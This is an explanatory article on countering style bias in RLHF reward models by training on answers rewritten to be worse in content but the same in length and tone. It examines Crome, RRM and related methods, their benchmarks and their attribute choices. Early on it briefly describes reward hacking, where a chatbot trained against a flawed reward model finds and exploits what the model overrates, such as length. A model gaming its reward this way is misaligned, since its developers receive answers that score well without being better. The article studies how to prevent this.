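# Training reward models with answers made worse in content but not in style

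## Why reward models need examples of lost quality

A reward model is a language model retrained to grade answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for better answers. Chatbot developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that steers a language model towards answers people prefer. Mistakes in the scores affect what the chatbot learns. For example, if the reward model gives answers higher scores just for being long, the chatbot learns to write long answers.

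Reward models often give answers extra credit for style, and one remedy is to change the training data. A language model rewrites a good answer so that it loses something important, such as a correct fact or a necessary step, while keeping the same length, layout and tone. The reward model is then trained on both versions, with the original marked as better.

### Learning from preference pairs

Reward models learn from choices between answers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which labellers see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. In some datasets, a language model picks instead. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair. Developers then copy a language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They train the copy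 until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability. If the answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers to the same prompt score 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that labellers would choose the first answer about 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give about 82%, and a score means little without another answer to the same prompt to compare it with.

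A pairwise model takes the prompt and both answers together and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one, rather than scoring each answer separately. The probability it gives to "A" serves as the preference probability. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a model of this type and randomly swapped the order of the answers so that it could not learn to favour whichever came first.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The chatbot writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the chatbot itself, by adjusting it to maximise

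average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answers have drifted from those it used to give, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Both uses involve searching possible answers for ones that score well. If the reward model overrates something, the search will tend to find it, which researchers call reward hacking.

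### When length predicts the label

Imagine ten preference pairs in which the labellers always picked the answer with the better content. In nine of the ten, that answer was also the longer one. Here are four of them, including the exception:

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Words | Rejected answer | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil rice? | Gives the time and the amount of water | 80 | Gives the time only | 15 |
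| Why is the sky blue? | Explains how air scatters sunlight | 120 | Claims that the sky reflects the sea | 40 |
| How do I reset my router? | Lists every step | 95 | Leaves out the last step | 60 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 1 | Describes Sydney as the capital | 70 |

A rule that only counts words gets nine of the ten pairs right, while a model that could judge content would get all ten. Their scores during training are therefore close, and counting is far easier to learn. Liu and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a style cue and quality are perfectly correlated, and show that no training on such data can reveal whether the cue or quality determined the labels.

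Real datasets favor longer answers less strongly. In the roughly 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, about 60% of the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, found an even weaker preference for length. Its reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. It chose the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. So length need not dominate a reward model's choices.

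Length is only one of many cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists others that are easy to count: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and words repeated from the user's question. Such cues can also appear in test sets. In the mathematics items of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, every correct answer puts its result in a typeset box and every wrong answer puts it under a heading. A model that scores boxed answers higher could get all of these items right without checking any arithmetic. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats, and accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%.

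As a test, Liu and colleagues put the words "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data, then added them at random to candidate answers in best-of-8 and best-of-64 selection. The ordinary reward model picked answers with this useless opening more often than a reward model trained with their remedy did.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

More data of the same kind would not make the word-counting rule fail, because length and quality would be correlated in the new pairs too. Training needs pairs in which length does not indicate quality. Counterfactual pairs are designed to separate the two. Each contains an answer and the version that would have existed if only one property had been different.

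The approach comes from text classification. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used film reviews that a program had to classify as positive or negative. They paid crowd workers to rewrite each review so that the opposite label applied, and told them to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker made a negative remark about a sports film positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8.

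Ordinary classifiers did badly on the rewrites. A support vector machine, a simple program that weighs individual words, was trained on about 1,700 original reviews and classified new originals with 80.0% accuracy. Its accuracy on rewritten reviews was 51.0%, about the same as chance. After training on originals and rewrites together, it reached 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on rewrites. The combined set was twice as large, but the extra data explains little of the improvement on rewrites. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the program on the same number of reviews, all of them originals, its accuracy on rewrites was only 54.3%.

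This happened because the workers left some words unchanged. In the original reviews, "horror" was associated with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones, so the classifier gave weight to both. The workers didn't need to change either word to reverse a reviewer's opinion. A horror film that a reviewer disliked was still a horror film in the version that praised it, so once both versions were in the training data, the word no longer predicted the reviewer's opinion.

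This result may not carry over to today's reward models, for two reasons. BERT, a larger model already trained on a great deal of other text, lost much less accuracy on the rewrites to begin with (87.4% down to 82.2%). BERT could also learn to tell a rewritten review from an original 77.3% of the time, so the edits left detectable traces.

### Changing the style or changing the content

A film review has its own label, but in preference data the label belongs to a pair of answers, which allows two ways of making a counterfactual. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates the properties that make an answer better for its prompt, such as factual accuracy or relevance, from those that merely go along with preferred answers, such as length or formatting. These can be called quality attributes and style attributes. A rewrite can change either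 kind while holding the other fixed.

A style-only pair might set the 120-word explanation of the blue sky beside a 50-word version with the same content. The pair is labeled a tie, so the difference in length should not change the score. A word counter fails here because it prefers the longer version. But a model that gave every answer the same score would pass, because σ(0) is 0.5, which matches the tie label. Such pairs teach a reward model what to ignore, but they cannot teach it to recognize a wrong explanation because they contain no examples of one.

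In a degraded pair, the rewrite changes the content. The rewritten blue-sky answer still has 120 words and the same confident tone, but it now wrongly states that air absorbs every colour except blue. The label marks the original as better. Both answers have the same number of words, so the word-counting rule can only guess. If ten such pairs are added to the ten above, the rule's expected score drops from 90% to 70%, because it gets nine of the first ten right and about five of the new ones by luck. In an upgraded pair, the rewrite repairs a weak answer in one respect, and the label marks the rewrite as better.

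Degraded pairs don't teach a reward model to stop favoring longer answers. Suppose the model computes its score as quality plus a bonus for length. Both answers in a degraded pair have the same length, so the bonus cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference r₁ − r₂ and the model gets every pair right. Training on these pairs therefore doesn't reduce the bonus, which can still lead the model to prefer a long mediocre answer to a short good one.

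Wu and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms. They call a reward model robust if its judgements stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and sensitive if its judgements respond to changes in meaning. They treat research on the two as complementary.

Correcting for style may not be enough, even though the original preference pairs already contain differences in quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer averaging about 184 words with short and padded versions of a correct answer, which averaged about 171 and 477 words. A sound model should prefer the correct answer equally often at either length. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long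 answers, gave the padded correct answer a lower score, sometimes below that of the shorter wrong answer. The curation had changed how these models responded to length without teaching them to check reliably whether an answer was correct.

The other study, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), examined the problem in reinforcement learning. It trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every word fragment the model produced. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Neither the overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy appeared without the length penalty. This is probably because style cues overlap, so a chatbot that can no longer gain reward through length gains it through another cue, in this case a confident tone. The result shows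 the risk of correcting one style attribute at a time while others can still raise the reward. It does not show that style-only pairs would fail in the same way, because a length penalty is a blunter tool.

### Crome, RRM and the two benchmarks

Srivastava and colleagues propose Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), which trains a reward model both to respond to quality and to ignore style. For each prompt, a language model names the quality attributes that matter and writes degraded and upgraded versions of existing answers. To teach the reward model to ignore style, Crome places two answers under an unrelated prompt, where neither is useful, and labels them a tie. Unlike building pairs that differ only in style, this doesn't require listing the style attributes in advance, which helps when there are many and some are unknown.

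Language models also remove the main practical obstacle in the 2019 work, where each rewritten review took a person about five minutes and cost 65 cents. Changing only one thing is still difficult. Srivastava and colleagues concede that a perfect counterfactual text is unattainable and that some style attributes may change along with the quality attribute. For example, an answer that loses a necessary step will usually get shorter unless something fills the space. Such unintended changes can let the reward model rely on style again.

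The remedy Liu and colleagues tested is Robust Reward Model training (RRM), Crome's main competitor. RRM adds training pairs by borrowing answers from other prompts. It labels an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as a tie. This takes little work, because it requires no new text, and it balances style cues across winners and losers. But the borrowed answer is usually off-topic, so a model can get these added pairs right from the topic alone, without assessing whether the on-topic answer is correct.

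Most of the evidence on whether these methods work comes from two benchmarks. RewardBench gives a reward model a prompt with a better and a worse answer and measures how often the model scores the better one higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Its four parts are Chat, Chat-Hard (trick questions and answers that look good but miss the instruction), Safety, and Reasoning, where many items pair working code with buggy code. Crome's reward models have average RewardBench scores up to 5.3 percentage points higher than RRM's. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor on which models score about 20 points lower.

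reWordBench takes RewardBench items and alters them in 28 ways that should leave the ranking of the two answers unchanged, from paraphrases and typing errors to stray quotation marks. It mainly tests whether a reward model ignores what it should ignore, while RewardBench mainly tests whether it notices what it should notice. Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench when Srivastava and colleagues ran their tests, so the Crome figures come from a reconstruction made with advice from its creators.

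## Choosing which quality to remove

In Crome, the language model that rewrites the answers also chooses which quality of an answer to make worse. In the main experiments, this model was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### From a prompt to five attributes

Srivastava and colleagues first show the rewriting model a prompt and the two answers from the original preference pair, without marking which one labellers preferred. They ask it for five attributes that matter in grading an answer to that prompt. The attributes should be mutually exclusive and depend largely on the question. Each gets an importance weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1.

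A name like "accuracy" gives little guidance on what to change in a particular answer. So for each attribute, the rewriting model gets a second request, to list exactly five concrete elements that raise or lower it. This request does reveal which answer labellers accepted. The elements should apply to any answer to the question, and the two answers serve only as illustrations.

In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Both answers contain a table with greenhouse gas emissions and changes in land use. The preferred answer also explains that the gases trap heat, and adds that there are other causes. The rejected answer omits both points and ends by sending the reader to a "Table 1" that isn't there. The rewriting model produced these attributes, shown with some of their elements:

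| Attribute | Weight | Raises it | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | A correct account of how the gases trap heat | False or irrelevant details |
| Completeness | 0.25 | The mechanism behind each cause | Missing explanations |
| Clarity | 0.20 | Specific examples | References to something the reader can't see |
| Format | 0.15 | A table with suitable column headings | None listed |
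| Conciseness | 0.10 | Simple, direct vocabulary | Redundant information |

The weights seem to have no effect on training. For each attribute, whatever its weight, Crome writes one degraded version of the preferred answer and one upgraded version of the rejected answer. The published rewriting instructions don't include the weights, and the training formula counts every surviving degraded or upgraded pair equally, so a pair about conciseness matters as much as one about accuracy.

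The attributes also overlap, despite the instruction to keep them separate. Explaining how each cause warms the planet raises accuracy, completeness and clarity, so a rewrite that removes the explanation lowers all three. The label on that pair is still correct, but the pair no longer isolates one attribute. Conciseness is a bigger problem, because the rewriting model listed "omission of essential details or context" among the elements that raise it. In an upgraded pair built on that element, the answer labeled as improved would have lost something essential.

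### When format counts as quality

Format and conciseness carry a quarter of the weight in this example, although Srivastava and colleagues elsewhere use formatting and length as examples of style attributes. Whether format counts as quality or style depends on what the user asked for. Here the user wanted a table, so an answer in plain paragraphs falls short even if it is accurate. If the user had only asked what causes global warming, a table would have been a matter of presentation, and a reward model that favoured tables would have had the kind of bias Crome should remove.

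The division between quality and style also depends on the prompt. Srivastava and colleagues count fluency as a style attribute in one of their control experiments. But when a user wants an Italian sentence translated into Polish, fluency is one of the qualities that make the translation good, and the rewriting model listed it as one. Spelling matters much more when a user wants a text corrected than when they ask why the sky is blue. This variation is the best argument for choosing attributes prompt by prompt.

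Conciseness is harder to defend. The user asked for a table but didn't ask for it to be short. Gemini also named conciseness for questions about where the internet protocol TCP sits in a standard model of network layers and what "atomic domain" means in databases, though neither user asked for brevity. Simple factual questions may deserve short answers, but that is a general preference about length, which separating quality from style was supposed to keep out of the labels.

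Naming conciseness as a quality also creates an exception to the rule that training on degraded pairs doesn't change a reward model's bonus for length. A rewrite that lowers conciseness adds words, so the longer answer is the rejected one, and training on the pair directly reduces the bonus. If Crome's reward models handle long answers better than others do, this may be partly because the rewriting model treated length as part of quality on some prompts.

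### The causal graph and its assumption

Srivastava and colleagues set out their reasoning in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The prompt Q determines which quality attributes of an answer A matter, written C(A). The prompt and the quality attributes together determine the true reward R*, the score that an ideal judge would give. No arrow runs from the style attributes, SP(A), to R*. They are only correlated with quality and with the prompt, for instance because a writer who checks facts carefully also tends to write at length. The assumption is

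R*(Q, A) = f*(Q, C(A))

Srivastava and colleagues assume that an answer's length and tone add no information about the true reward once the prompt and the quality attributes are known. They also assume that f* is stable, so using different labellers or a different chatbot to write the answers might change the correlations with style but would not change f*. Finally, they assume that there are far fewer quality attributes than style attributes.

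The equation is close to a definition. If people prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers, then brevity affects the true reward and belongs in C(A). As long as attributes can be added to C(A), no evidence could refute the equation. Stability is a more substantial claim, but it is doubtful, since one labeller may want a brief answer where another wants a thorough one. It is also unclear whether five attributes from a language model capture C(A). Srivastava and colleagues describe the graph as conceptual and the model's attributes as proxies.

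In their 2025 preprint, Srivastava and colleagues tried to show mathematically that changing quality attributes alone is enough, however many style attributes exist. They treated every attribute as a switch with two positions. The true reward depended on a small number of quality attributes and combinations of two, and each rewrite flipped exactly one quality attribute. Style attributes were then identical in both answers, so their direct effects cancelled. With k quality attributes, ℓ style attributes and m rewritten pairs, the error in what the reward model learns is at most proportional to

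4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)

The number of style attributes appears only inside a logarithm, so increasing it from a thousand to a million raises the second term by about 41% when k is small.

The proof gives little assurance about Crome as built. With the constants used in the proof and k = 5, the bound permits an error more than four times the combined size of the true coefficients, which describe how much each attribute matters. Estimating every coefficient as zero would guarantee a smaller error. The proof also requires that changing a quality attribute never changes style, but Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the preprint that changing clarity can change an answer's length. They call the guarantees only indicative, and the conference version omits the derivation and lists formal guarantees as future work.

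### When the rewriting model names the wrong attributes

The theorem also assumes that the rewrites target the true quality attributes, but the rewriting model can miss one. No degraded pair then targets that attribute, and the reward model has to learn about it mainly from the original preference data, as it would without Crome. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a 100-word article about learning JavaScript. Srivastava and colleagues tried two rewriting models, and neither listed length, although one listed "format", which may have been meant to cover it.

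Treating a style attribute as quality does more harm, because the resulting pair carries a label. Suppose the rewriting model lists confidence as a quality of good answers about the blue sky. It would then write a hesitant version with the same facts, and that version would be labeled as worse. Both rewriting models did list confidence for a logic puzzle about a baby dressed in pink, where the preferred answer was that one cannot tell. The word may refer to confidence suited to the evidence, but it is too short a description to be sure. When Srivastava and colleagues deliberately used style attributes as targets, the reward model performed worse than Crome's.

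The published procedure has no clear safeguard against such mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues report reviewing the list of attributes for coherence and consistency, but the checking instructions they print apply only to the finished rewrites. The check is whether the named attribute changed and everything else stayed the same, so a hesitant version of the blue-sky answer would pass.

Evidence on how much bad criteria can hurt comes from a different use of them, in which a language model reads a rubric, or list of grading criteria, before judging two answers. *C2* (2026) had models write five rubrics for each example. The study then compared rubrics rated 4 or 5 for quality with rubrics rated 1 or 2, on 300 examples that had at least one of each. The judges were two language models, Tulu3 and Qwen3:

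| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3 accuracy | Qwen3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Randomly chosen | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A poor rubric lowered each judge's performance by about 11 percentage points compared with no rubric. These figures don't apply directly to Crome, whose reward model is not given the attributes and is influenced by them only through the training pairs. The drop still makes it unsafe to assume that a language model's criteria are harmless when they are wrong.

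### Fixed lists and generated rubrics

A fixed list, such as correctness, completeness and relevance, would avoid some of these mistakes. Developers could inspect it once, and a model could not add confidence or conciseness for a particular prompt. But the list would not cover the requested table or the grammar of a translation. In the attribute lists that Srivastava and colleagues print for ten prompts, those three make up only about a third of the attributes Gemini chose. Many of the others are specific to the task, such as spelling for a correction or efficiency for code.

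The only fixed list they tested contained style attributes, not quality attributes, so we can't tell from its poor results whether choosing attributes separately for each prompt is worth the trouble.

Research on rubrics involves the same choice. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes criteria written by people, by another model, and by the reward model itself. According to the survey, a missing requirement or an irrelevant criterion can make the final reward misleading even when the accompanying explanation reads well.

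Several methods derive the criteria from preference pairs. *OpenRubrics* (2025) shows a model the preferred and rejected answers and asks for criteria that separate them. *CDRRM* (2026) has a model write a profile of each answer, then asks for a short rubric that explains the difference between the profiles. Unlike Crome, both then have a language model judge the original pair using the rubric, and keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the original label.

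The check would catch a rubric that contradicts the labellers, but it does little to catch one that rewards style. If labellers tended to choose longer answers, a criterion that rewards extra detail would often match their choices and pass. Asking what separates the preferred answer from the rejected one carries the same risk, since the most visible difference may be length. Crome's first request is safer in this respect because it doesn't identify the preferred answer.

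*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. A model writes and checks a rubric for each preference pair, and a language model then merges these into one structured rubric for later use. Merging Crome's attributes in a similar way would give developers a list short enough to inspect, but the list would fit individual prompts somewhat less well.

Rubrics written by people still work better than those written by models. In *RubricBench* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-v3.2 raised its accuracy as a judge from 38.8% to 57.8% by writing its own criteria first. Human-written criteria brought a further gain of about 26%, and the gain was similar for small judges and the strongest models tested. *RubricBench* concludes that the models can apply good criteria but often fail to write them.

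*RubricRAG* (2026) reports that, on health questions, generated criteria captured some of the general intent of the experts' criteria but lacked their fine detail and clinical grounding. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions brought its own rubrics closer to the experts'. Crome's rewriting model gets no such examples. Crome's second request, for concrete elements, may supply some of the missing detail, but Srivastava and colleagues did not compare the elements with anything an expert wrote.

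### Agreement between rewriting models

If the attributes reflected the prompt more than the habits of one language model, different models should name similar ones. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on 50 random prompts from UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they used for training. They compared the lists from Gemini 2.0 Flash with those from Gemma-3-27B-IT, a smaller open model also from Google, and asked two newer models to count how many attributes the two lists for each prompt shared. GPT-5.1 counted 3.72 out of 5 on average, and Gemini 3 Pro counted 3.52.

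The printed examples suggest that matches were counted generously. For a prompt about simulating genetic mutations in C#, the count is five out of five, even though two of Gemini's attributes, explanation and analysis, match nothing on Gemma's list, because two of Gemini's other attributes are each counted twice. If each attribute could be matched only once, the average for the ten printed examples would fall from 4.0 to 3.7.

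Some of this agreement would appear even if the models' lists didn't depend on the prompt, because attributes like correctness and clarity suit almost any question. Gemini's lists for the unrelated TCP and database questions share four of five attributes. Srivastava and colleagues don't report how much lists for unrelated prompts overlap on average, so it is unclear how much of the agreement between the models is specific to the prompt. Agreement also doesn't show that the attributes are right, as the models' shared choice of confidence for the logic puzzle illustrates.

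*RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compared rubrics written by models from different companies. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 each wrote rubrics for 200 training examples, and the rubrics led to broadly similar scores. A version revised by people was generally stricter, mainly because the reviewers tightened criteria that were too lenient or vague. The models therefore seem to have shared this weakness, which comparing them only with one another would not have revealed.

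Crome's reward model scored 2.7 percentage points lower on RewardBench when Gemma replaced Gemini. Gemma both identified the attributes and wrote the altered answers in that experiment, so the drop could come from worse attributes, worse rewrites or both.

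## Writing a worse answer in the same style

For each preference pair, Crome's rewriting model writes ten new answers, a degraded and an upgraded one for each of the five attributes. The UltraFeedback dataset has about 60,000 pairs, so this makes roughly 600,000 rewrites before any checking. It is much harder for a language model to make an answer worse in only one respect, with the same length, layout and tone, than to just make it worse.

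### Instructions for the rewriting model

Srivastava and colleagues give the model the question, the preferred answer, the name of one attribute and the list of elements that raise or lower it. They ask for an answer that is significantly worse on that attribute and strictly the same in every other way. The model should follow five steps:

1. Read the question, the answer and the elements.
2. Find which elements the answer contains, and whether each raises or lowers the attribute.
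3. Distort those elements until the attribute is much weaker, leaving the other attributes intact.
4. Confirm that the attribute has dropped and nothing else has changed, and revise the answer if necessary.
5. Return the new answer.

Step 4 may not achieve much, because the model outputs its analysis and strategy and then the finished answer, with no written draft to reread. Any real check has to come from a separate request afterwards.

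The instructions also don't mention length, tone or layout. They tell the model to preserve "all other aspects" of the answer, which should include style, but a model could take this to mean mainly the other four attributes on its list. Leaving out specific style attributes fits Crome's aim of working without a list of them. Still, a limit on length would be easy to add, and length is the style attribute that rewrites change most visibly.

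Asking for a significant drop in quality makes the label reliable, because hardly anyone would prefer the rewrite. But it also makes the pair easy to judge, and a reward model learns little about close calls from obviously bad answers.

Srivastava and colleagues print only the instructions for non-safety prompts. It is unclear how Crome degrades an answer that refuses a dangerous request, although its largest gain over RRM was in the Safety part of RewardBench.

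### Upgraded pairs start from the rejected answer

For upgraded pairs, the model gets nearly the same instructions, but it starts from the rejected answer and has to improve one attribute. In the global-warming example, the accuracy upgrade adds that greenhouse gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more sunlight.

Degrading good answers and upgrading weak ones makes sense because good answers have more quality to lose and weak ones have more to gain. Using both kinds of pair also means that the rewrite is sometimes the better answer and sometimes the worse one. A reward model trained only on degraded pairs, where the rewrite is always worse, could learn to mark down anything that sounds like Gemini, the rewriting model.

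Upgrades can also change more than they should. All five upgrades dropped the rejected answer's reference to a missing "Table 1". Dropping it was a legitimate repair for clarity and format, but in the accuracy upgrade it was an off-target change, meaning it altered something other than the attribute the rewrite was supposed to change.

### Ten rewrites of one pair

Srivastava and colleagues print all ten rewrites for the global-warming question. The preferred answer has 135 words and the rejected answer has 64, not counting the symbols that draw the table.

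| Attribute | Preferred answer made worse | Words | Rejected answer made better | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | False claims replace the explanations | 123 | Explains how each cause warms the planet | 96 |
| Completeness | The description column is empty | 55 | Adds explanations and mentions other causes | 107 |
| Clarity | The explanations are gone | 100 | Adds explanations and defines "albedo" | 90 |
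| Format | The table becomes a paragraph | 132 | Adds an introductory sentence | 69 |
| Conciseness | Repetition and filler | 218 | Loses the column headings | 55 |

In eight of the ten pairs, the answer labelled as better is also longer. The two conciseness pairs are the exceptions. Always choosing the longer answer would be right for 80% of these pairs, compared with about 60% in the data that Liu and colleagues used.

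One prompt isn't enough to show how common this is, but the cause is likely to be general. Removing an explanation shortens an answer and adding one lengthens it, so length can correlate with quality in both degraded and upgraded pairs.

The format rewrite still begins with an introduction to a table, but no table follows, so the introduction is now false. The conciseness rewrite adds a correct explanation that the original lacked, that greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation and stop it escaping into space. A reader who wanted to understand global warming might prefer this version, but it is labeled as worse. The conciseness rewrite also contradicts itself. According to one sentence, cleared land reflects less sunlight, but according to the next, clearing trees causes warming because sunlight "is reflected back".

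### Losing correctness

Correctness is the easiest quality to remove without changing the style. In an answer about the capital of Australia, replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" makes the answer wrong but leaves its length and layout the same.

It is harder to make one fact wrong in a longer answer without changing anything else, because other sentences depend on that fact. Suppose an answer says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then explains that it was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. If the model writing the worse answer replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney" in the first sentence, the explanation makes no sense. The model can leave the contradiction or rewrite the explanation, which changes more of the text. The typical unintended side effect is therefore a loss of coherence. A reward model could then give the answer a lower score for contradicting itself, without having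 learned which city is the capital.

The accuracy rewrite of the global-warming answer contradicts itself. It keeps the table and most of the length, and replaces the heat-trapping explanation with the claim that the gases "make the sky brighter". But after listing two causes, it says that global warming has one major cause and that the two are really the same thing, so anyone who read the table could tell that something was wrong.

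The vocabulary also changed, from albedo, water cycling and energy balance in the original to only the colour of the ground in the rewrite. This is vaguer but hardly false, since albedo measures how much light a surface reflects. A reward model could rank the pair correctly by favouring technical terms, which would be a style cue in many other answers.

Inserting a false claim also makes an answer less accurate only if the claim it replaces was true. In one pair, the preferred answer claimed that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, but it usually reflects more. The rewrite replaced this with another doubtful claim, that the land becomes smoother and so warms the planet. The pair is still labeled correctly because the other changes clearly make the answer worse, but this change doesn't help train the reward model to prefer accurate answers.

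### Losing completeness

If the model deletes the last step from the 95-word answer about resetting a router, the answer might shrink to 80 words, and length alone would then be enough to identify the better version.

The model could fill the gap left by the removed step, but the added text can introduce other flaws. Repeating an earlier step restores the length but makes the answer less concise, and a remark about why routers need resetting makes it less relevant. The neatest solution is probably to replace the step with a sentence that lacks its useful content, such as "then complete the remaining setup as usual" instead of an explanation of how to reconnect to the network. The answer keeps its length and number of steps, but the user still gets stuck.

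The printed examples don't do this. The completeness rewrite leaves the two description cells blank, which removes 80 of the 135 words and makes the table look broken. The clarity rewrite adds no words and deletes 35: the sentence about trapped heat, the phrase about warming effects and the deforestation example. The remaining sentences are as easy to read as before, but the answer has lost information, so the pair is closer to an example of reduced completeness than of reduced clarity.

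### Losing relevance

An answer can be true, complete and well written but useless because it addresses a different question. If someone asks how long to boil rice, the model could write 80 careful words about storing cooked rice in the fridge, matching the original answer in length and tone.

If the question were how to boil rice and the worse answer explained how to store it, the two answers would differ in topic and vocabulary. The worse answer would use words such as "container" and "fridge" instead of "boil", "simmer" and "minutes", so a reward model could pick the better answer by counting how many words each shares with the question. This would not work if both answers were about boiling rice and one gave the wrong time.

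A subtler rewrite would explain how long to soak rice before boiling it. This uses much of the same vocabulary but doesn't answer the question. However, as the rewrite's topic gets closer to the original's, it becomes less certain that the rewrite is worse. Some users would find the soaking time helpful, and an answer that covered both soaking and boiling might be better than the original.

### Injecting a small error into a correct solution

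Mathematical solutions can be made wrong in a more controlled way, because changing a single number can be enough. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, found that about 75% of the language model Qwen2-7B's mistakes were small errors within a step, such as miscalculations, wrong substitutions and missing terms. They built training pairs around such errors.

Xu and colleagues first have a model solve each problem five times, and compare the final answers with the known result to find a correct solution and an incorrect one. The same model then edits the correct solution one step at a time. For each step, they give the model the problem, the earlier steps and an instruction to replace, swap or delete something. It might change 12 × 15 = 180 to 12 × 15 = 170. An edit alters only about ten tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They discard a pair if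 the two versions differ by too many characters.

The style barely changes here, and the drop in quality is far subtler than in Crome's accuracy rewrite. Someone has to check the arithmetic to see which version is better. But the character limit restricts only the size of an edit and doesn't ensure that the edit introduces an error. Xu and colleagues argue that almost any change to a number or symbol spoils a mathematical step. This is usually true, but swapping the two numbers in an addition leaves the sum the same.

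Training on the pairs also improved the models' own mathematics. Qwen2-7B went from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 85.4% to 88.4% on GSM8K, which contains school problems. The gain cannot all be attributed to the edited pairs, because training also used ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Two larger models solved the same number of the 30 problems in the harder AIME 2024 contest before and after training. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, which the models failed for reasons other than small slips.

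This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because Xu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO has trouble with nearly identical answers, because lowering the probability of the wrong one can also lower that of the right one. Xu and colleagues added a second training term to prevent this. A reward model should not need that term, since it only has to score the right answer higher than the wrong one and doesn't have to write either.

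The main limitation of small edits is that they don't work for every subject. Changing a detail in code, a date or a measurement can make an answer wrong, but no ten-token edit reliably makes career advice less complete.

### Answering a slightly different question

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) produces worse answers by changing the question rather than rewriting a good answer. A language model answers the user's instruction, then writes a modified instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical". It writes a good answer to the modified instruction, and that answer becomes the worse one for the original. These pairs, made without human labels, are used to train a language model to act as a judge. The order of the two answers is shuffled so that the judge can't learn to choose by position.

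For the rice question, the modified instruction might be "How long should I soak rice?" The answer would be fluent and well organised, because the model would be responding normally to that instruction. Deliberately degrading an answer, by contrast, can make it sound strange. A judge cannot identify the better answer in these pairs by looking for contradictions or odd claims.

This method controls style only loosely, however. The same model writes both answers, so their tone is probably similar, but their sentences need not correspond. One answer could have 60 words and the other 200, or one could use a list because its instruction called for one. These differences may average out over many pairs, unless the modified instructions tend to be longer or more complicated than the originals.

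The closer the modified instruction is to the original, the harder it is to identify the worse answer. If the original asks how long to cook rice and the modified one asks about roasting potatoes, the topic alone shows which answer is worse. If the modified one asks "How many minutes does rice need on the stove?", the supposedly worse answer may be just as good, which would make the label wrong. Pairs between these extremes help teach the reward model to pay attention to the details of an instruction, but they help much less with spotting false facts, because the worse answer may be entirely accurate.

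### Borrowing an answer from another prompt

RRM takes its worse answers from other prompts, so the rice question might get an answer about tax returns. Srivastava and colleagues accept that this can teach a reward model a basic sense of relevance, but argue that changing one attribute at a time also teaches it to tell two relevant answers apart.

Borrowing holds nothing fixed within a single pair. The tax answer may be three times as long as the rice answer and full of headings. RRM instead relies on chance, as a medical trial does when it assigns patients to treatments at random. Any one borrowed answer may be unusually long, but over thousands of pairs the long ones appear with both labels.

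This gives borrowing, though crude, one advantage over rewriting. The differences in length it introduces are random, so they matter less as the dataset grows. Rewrites that omit content are always shorter, and adding more of them only repeats that pattern.

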